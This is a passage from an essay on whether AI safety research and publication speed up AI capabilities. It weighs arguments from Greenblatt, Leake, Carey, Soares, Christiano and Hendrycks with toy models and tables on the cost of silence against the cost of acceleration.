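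Still, the relevant quantity is the difference that one more competitor made, not the company's whole output. Most of Anthropic's engineers would have worked on AI somewhere else, and other investors had money to spend. One early investor, apparently Tallinn, wrote that the company would have had no trouble raising the same sum without him, perhaps at a better price, though he thought pointing to sympathetic investors might have helped with recruiting. One commenter in 2023 guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped up AI by three to five months over about nine months, because every new feature it shipped put pressure on its competitors. That is a very large effect for a company that had only just released its first product, and the comment offered little evidence for it.

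People on the other side of the argument don't always think the effect was small. In a later dispute, a defender of Anthropic's founding and of safety-minded people working at labs estimated that the world would have had "a couple more years" without either. He thought the extra time would have been worthless, because the labs would have cared less about safety and the public would have noticed the danger later. He was arguing that the acceleration was worthwhile, which can't support the claim that it was negligible.

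The participant who had opened the 2026 discussion accepted much of this about the past but expected the future to be different. In their view, safety people did a fairly small share of all capabilities work but a considerably larger share of the work by people who took general AI seriously, which is how they came to help create the labs. Now that the labs and many ordinary researchers take it seriously too, someone persuaded by a friend to work on safety should speed up AI much less than a newcomer did in 2015 or 2020.

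Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people were trying to build general AI in 2019 and 20,000 are trying now. One more person would have added 1 percent to the effort in 2019 but would add only 0.005 percent today. So a community could have contributed a very large share of past progress even though its next member will have almost no effect. The largest companies' spending plans are good evidence that they no longer need to be persuaded of AI's potential.

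The other participant doubted that belief in general AI was the scarce thing. They argued that many researchers now talk about it because it has become socially acceptable, and that people who follow prestige are unlikely to work out what comes next. In their view, people who think for themselves about advanced AI speed others up by laying out a conceptual roadmap, and often by working on it themselves. As evidence, they claimed that most people at OpenAI and DeepMind still don't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously, that people at Anthropic do, and that this helped Anthropic catch up from very far behind. The participant also thought Barnes now underestimates how much METR contributes to acceleration, but didn't explain how. METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete could contribute by giving companies and investors a target and a trend to extrapolate.

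The claim about Anthropic is hard to separate from other explanations. Its founders had already built GPT-3, experience few other teams had, and they raised billions of dollars. Nobody has measured what staff at the three labs believe, either. The claim is at least consistent with Anthropic's decision to make its models good at programming, since a company that expects AI to speed up its own development has a reason to do that. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which didn't grow out of the safety community, also came within months of the frontier. They did it by following an approach others had already developed, which shows that such an approach is easy to copy but doesn't show who will develop the next one.

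A fair test would be to list the main changes of direction at the labs since about 2023, such as long chains of thought and agents that write code, and trace who first made a serious case for each. If safety people did so far more often than expected from their numbers, the argument fails for people who publish ideas about what to build next, however crowded the field is now. It could still hold for most findings about training. The two participants were arguing mainly about people who found companies, forecast the course of AI or persuade others to take it seriously, and explaining why large learning rates make training unstable is a different kind of work.

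## If the effect is small, does that settle whether to publish?

A researcher who expects a paper to speed up AI by a few hours still has to weigh what the paper does for safety against the harm those hours could do. Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asked safety researchers to stop publishing nearly everything they learn about AI and to share it only with people they trust. The argument that followed was largely about whether a small effect is acceptable.

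### What silence would cost

One respondent, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If both groups are equally able, moving every safety researcher to full-time capabilities work would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10 percent. The respondent compared this with a case in which safety researchers stay in safety but stop publishing, and assumed that this would slow safety progress by 50 percent.

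These two percentages measure different things, but a simple model puts them on the same scale. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away and the safety field does one unit of work a year. If publishing speeds up capabilities by the full 10 percent, AI arrives after about 9.1 years, and the field has done 9.1 units by then. If the field goes silent, AI arrives after ten years and the field has done five. Silence is better only if it slows safety work by less than

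a / (1 + a)

where a is the speedup that publishing causes. If a is 10 percent, the limit is about 9 percent. If a is 0.3 percent, the earlier estimate for the whole safety field based on Christiano's guesses, silence would have to cost safety less than 0.3 percent of its speed. Nobody has measured what silence would cost, and Greenblatt's 50 percent was only a supposition, but the true figure is surely above 0.3 percent.

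His headcount does leave out the fact that a published discovery can help every lab, while a secret one helps only the lab that made it. The earlier round numbers were 600 technical safety researchers and 6,000 technical staff at three labs. If the labs shared nothing, each could draw on the discoveries of 2,000 people, and 600 outsiders who published everything would add 30 percent to that. With the earlier exponent of 0.3 for diminishing returns, each lab would become about 8 percent faster. That is still below Greenblatt's limit of 10 percent, even if all 600 worked only on capabilities.

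Greenblatt allowed that his conclusion would fail if safety research produced findings that others weren't about to make, and that did much more for capabilities and profits than research aimed directly at those goals. His opponent offered RLHF as an example. Greenblatt doubted that example and disputed that safety research is like this in general. Like Christiano, though, he thought that people who care about safety may have sped up AI substantially by working directly on capabilities.

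The exception could change the answer. In the earlier table, safety researchers who each added ten times as much as a capabilities researcher sped up the field by 23 percent. In that case, not publishing would be better if it slowed safety work by less than about 19 percent. A good private network might keep the slowdown below that.

Another participant complained that Greenblatt's abstract model left out what people already know. The complaint is fair when the decision is about a single paper. Greenblatt's comparison is a good reason for the safety field as a whole to publish, but it offers little help in deciding whether to publish a plainly unusual result.

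### A small push in the wrong direction

Leake thinks a researcher should ask whether a finding helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. If it doesn't, she argues, publishing it raises the risk, and the amount "doesn't matter a whole lot", because the total risk is made up of many small contributions. She applies the same reasoning to ideas that are already public, arguing that if a ship has 85 percent sailed, it is better not to bring it to 87 percent.

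She gave several reasons to expect most findings to help capabilities more than alignment. The people trying to build superintelligence outnumber those trying to align it and have far more resources. Alignment methods are fragile, so a few changes can turn one into a method for building something unaligned. And if people who focus on alignment tend to reason better, they already have more of the ideas they need, so they gain less from other people's papers.

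Lawrence Chan thought the last point was probably backwards. Someone with a new idea for improving a model can check whether the model's prediction error falls, but someone with a theory of how a model might deceive its developers has no such number to check, and so needs other people's criticism more. This is a good answer for the more speculative kinds of safety research, but a weaker one for training science, because researchers can often test a claim about how networks learn by training one.

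When a commenter asked what was safe to publish, Leake favoured work on subjects such as decision theory and on what goals to give an AI, over work on how to make an AI pursue those goals. She thought even some of the work she favoured could backfire. By her standard, nearly all training science should stay private. One critic asked where the line would fall, and whether Turing and Babbage should have kept quiet too. The critic also argued that people can't do their best thinking in "conditions of paranoid secrecy".

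Leake's position was less absolute than her title. A commenter wrote that people should publish anything they expect to advance alignment more than capabilities, and that there is no reward for keeping quiet. She agreed, and said she wanted people to weigh the decision because many publish by default or overestimate the benefits. Both sides accept that benefits count but disagree about how large they are, which Chan suspected was the main disagreement. He wrote that if he thought alignment research achieved nothing, he would agree that people should stop publishing it, and might even want them to stop doing it.

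### When every researcher has the same excuse

Conjecture called it "dangerous decision theory" for alignment researchers to excuse their own small accelerations, since all of them could do the same. An engineer outside the safety field, one of 6,000 technical staff at the frontier labs, could make the same excuse. With the same exponent of 0.3, this engineer speeds up progress by about 0.005 percent, or about 26 minutes per year of research. If that made the engineer's work harmless, the same would be true for each of the 6,000, even though together they produce most of the progress.

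Greenblatt's limit of 10 percent and Christiano's estimate of less than 1 percent, though, already cover the whole safety field. On Christiano's guesses, even if every safety researcher excused themselves, their combined work would speed up AI by about a day per year of research. The collective objection therefore adds nothing to these estimates unless they leave something out, such as a single finding of enormous value or the safety teams inside labs.

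The engineer and the safety researcher also differ in the benefits they can weigh against the harm. Rohin Shah apparently made this point in his reply to Conjecture. He argued that the harm is probably small if others will soon do the same work, but that nobody could reasonably use this argument to defend pure capabilities work.

Conjecture also wanted a much higher standard of proof for work that advances capabilities. It argued that money and prestige reward such work, so people will find plausible arguments for it faster than they find their flaws, and that a group can go ahead without asking anyone else. Shah replied that the incentives he had felt at his two workplaces, including DeepMind's alignment team, mostly discouraged such work. They included social pressure to work on safety and discomfort at the thought of contributing to a catastrophe.

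His reply doesn't answer the worry about groups acting alone, because that worry doesn't depend on bad incentives. Suppose ten groups each make the same harmful discovery, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent.

### The ratio test

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule for the weighing in a short forum post. Let s be all the work that the world puts into safety and c all the work that it puts into capabilities. AI turns out well if s is large enough relative to c. Nobody knows how large that is, so on Carey's assumptions the chance of a good outcome rises steadily with s/c. A researcher who adds s_i to safety and c_i to capabilities improves the ratio if

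s_i / c_i > s / c

If the world devotes 3 percent of its AI research to safety, s/c is 3/97, or about 0.03. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1, so it easily passes. Carey concluded that typical safety researchers should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about how much they contribute to safety. He made exceptions for people who fixate on dangerous schemes outside current methods and for people whose work on forecasting AI uncovers the causes of AI progress. Research on scaling laws fits the second exception well.

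Another commenter applied similar reasoning to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, some of whom end up working on capabilities. In the commenter's invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme adds 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10 to one to 7 to one. Diminishing returns make the improvement smaller than it looks. If the speed of research in each field scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, safety research becomes 13 percent faster and capabilities research 1.5 percent faster.

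The ratio of safety work to capabilities work can improve while the outcome doesn't. Suppose the world does 97 units of capabilities work and 3 units of safety work a year, and powerful AI arrives after 1,000 units of capabilities work. The table shows what different projects would change.

| Project adds each year | AI arrives after | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.31 years | 30.9 units |
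| 1 unit of safety, 1 of capabilities | 10.20 years | 40.8 units |
| 0.04 of safety, 1 of capabilities | 10.20 years | 31.0 units |
| 0.02 of safety, 1 of capabilities | 10.20 years | 30.8 units |

All but the last project pass the test. If making AI safe takes 35 units of work, the half-and-half project prevents a catastrophe. If it takes 50, the catastrophe happens anyway, and the project only makes it happen 38 days sooner. The project with 0.04 units of safety also shortens the time available by 38 days and gains almost nothing. One commenter objected to the rule on these grounds, arguing that if the average participant does a lot of net harm, someone who does a little beats the average but still does harm.

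Another commenter thought Carey had chosen the wrong average, because a project has to beat the average over the whole period, and safety may get far more attention shortly before powerful AI arrives. If safety ends up with 20 percent of the total, s/c is 0.25, and the project with 0.04 units of safety fails the test.

The ratio also measures the value of time only by how much work people can do in it. Nate Soares gave a toy model in which time matters more. Alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these among themselves, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, losing two years is fatal, even if the work that brought AI two years closer also finished all the divisible research. Soares believed that research which advances both alignment and capabilities usually shortens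 the time left in exchange for progress on the divisible work, which wasn't the bottleneck.

Christiano, apparently, had a different complaint about the ratio, in his 2023 argument with Dan Hendrycks. He thought that 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capabilities were better than 1 unit of safety with none, although the ratio favours the second. He preferred to calculate

safety progress − X × acceleration

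where X is the price of acceleration. If X is 2, the two options score 8 and 1. This also leaves room for Soares's view, since someone who thinks that time is the bottleneck can set X very high.

### What a few days are worth

In the exchange where one participant compared interpretability to early research on nuclear fission, the other side doubted that even Gwern, an influential independent writer, explained 0.1 percent of the variation in capabilities. The participant replied that almost no individual does, but guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10 percent, which would raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percent, depending on how dangerous AI is.

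The 10 percent figure seems high, since Christiano's guesses for all safety research together come to about 0.3 percent. If risk changes in proportion to speed, then by the participant's conversion from speed to risk, a 0.3 percent speedup adds 0.003 to 0.03 percentage points to the chance of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 240,000 to 2.4 million deaths, or 400 to 4,000 for each of 600 safety researchers. So speeding up AI by about a day a year may do serious harm, even though the effect on its pace is tiny.

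A commenter on Soares's post, *A note about differential technological development*, took a different approach, focusing mainly on the period between people understanding roughly how to build general AI and that AI becoming strongly superintelligent. The commenter estimated that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. On that estimate, if capabilities research goes 10 percent faster during the period, the loss is about 0.07 to 0.14 percent, close to the bottom of the other range. Both estimates are intuitions, so their agreement is only mild support.

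The benefits of safety research need the same treatment. The next table shows how much the whole technical safety field must lower the risk of extinction for publishing openly to be better than not publishing, assuming the 0.3 percent speedup.

| Silence slows safety research by | Publishing is better if the field lowers the risk by more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006 to 0.06 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.03 to 0.3 points |
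| 1% | 0.3 to 3 points |

Someone who thinks the field lowers the risk by one point should favour publishing unless staying silent would lose almost nothing. If Greenblatt's exception held and the speedup were 23 percent, the threshold in the top row would rise to between 0.5 and 5 points, and many people who believe in safety research would be unsure whether to publish. Someone who thinks safety research achieves nothing should oppose publishing even at the lowest estimate of the harm.

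### Publishing some findings and not others

Few people in this argument want to publish everything or nothing. Marius Hobbhahn and Chan, who opened the 2023 discussion about publishing interpretability research, proposed deciding case by case, by comparing how easily a finding would advance alignment with how easily others could use it for capabilities. They also pointed out that researchers can share a finding with a few trusted colleagues, post it on an alignment forum, release it as a preprint or submit it to a conference. Each option reaches a wider audience than the one before, and a larger share of that audience doesn't care about safety.

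They thought most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small group of specialists, so private circulation could preserve much of it. It would do less for recruitment, the field's reputation and academics who need publications to get jobs. They considered a basic insight into how networks work riskier than a method for detecting something inside a finished network, and saw very little risk in one more example of a known mechanism. They advised caution in doubtful cases because publication can't be undone. They also expected a few decisions to matter far more than the rest, so several harmless papers are poor evidence that a much more important one will be harmless too.

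Soares thought that unusual research rarely shortens the time to powerful AI, but that when it does, it can shorten it by a lot, since nobody else was close to the same finding. He thought mainstream research is more likely to have some effect, but that others would probably have had the same idea within months or a few years. In the 2023 discussion, Neel Nanda said he thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice to publish, and that if a result would be harmful to publish, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. But researchers know least about what they will find when they are choosing a project.

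Hendrycks trusted researchers' judgement less. He agreed that the ratio of safety to capabilities is what ultimately matters, but he didn't want researchers to base decisions on it, because they are uncertain about the effects, face competition and strong rewards for making models more capable, and are tempted to reason in their own favour. He wanted them to aim for minimal gains in general capabilities and measure whether they had succeeded. For example, work on making a model truthful can improve its knowledge, its sense of how confident to be, or its honesty about what it believes. Hendrycks counted only the first as a gain in capabilities, so by his standard safety researchers should work on the other two.

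His rule covers general capabilities and ignores commercial value. He wrote that safer systems are easier to sell and that a rule against any such side effect would be self-defeating. Christiano apparently thought this understated the effect of safety work, because unreliability is a large part of what keeps AI out of products. Amodei has written that companies also avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can see inside the models, and that the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't measure the value of making models interpretable.

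Christiano also thought the rule would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays, and he wanted to see rough calculations supporting it. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building larger models early to study their dangers, because most of that research can wait until the models exist. For training science, Hendrycks's rule and Leake's would often lead to opposite decisions, since purely explanatory papers pass his measurements and she would want them kept private.

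In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that closing it would slow its growth. But he thought that if it succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capabilities improvements first, and researchers would have to start working in private before that happened. He wanted a network across organisations whose members shared their findings freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

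One commenter replied that Soares was assuming that the field advances through large insights. If interpretability instead improves as software does, through thousands of people using it, complaining about it and fixing it, secrecy would do far more harm. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if every developer could easily look inside their models. Another feared that secrecy would mostly restrain people who worry about safety, and leave the fastest systems to teams that expect more capable AI to align itself.

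It is also hard to tell when the time for secrecy has come. The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that sustained study of attention mechanisms has already led to many fundamental improvements, though often through informal analysis. If he is right, at least part of the field may have passed Soares's threshold without anyone noticing. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion, who expected deep understanding of networks to bring large capabilities gains, wanted safety groups to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, because they would have little time for this near the end.
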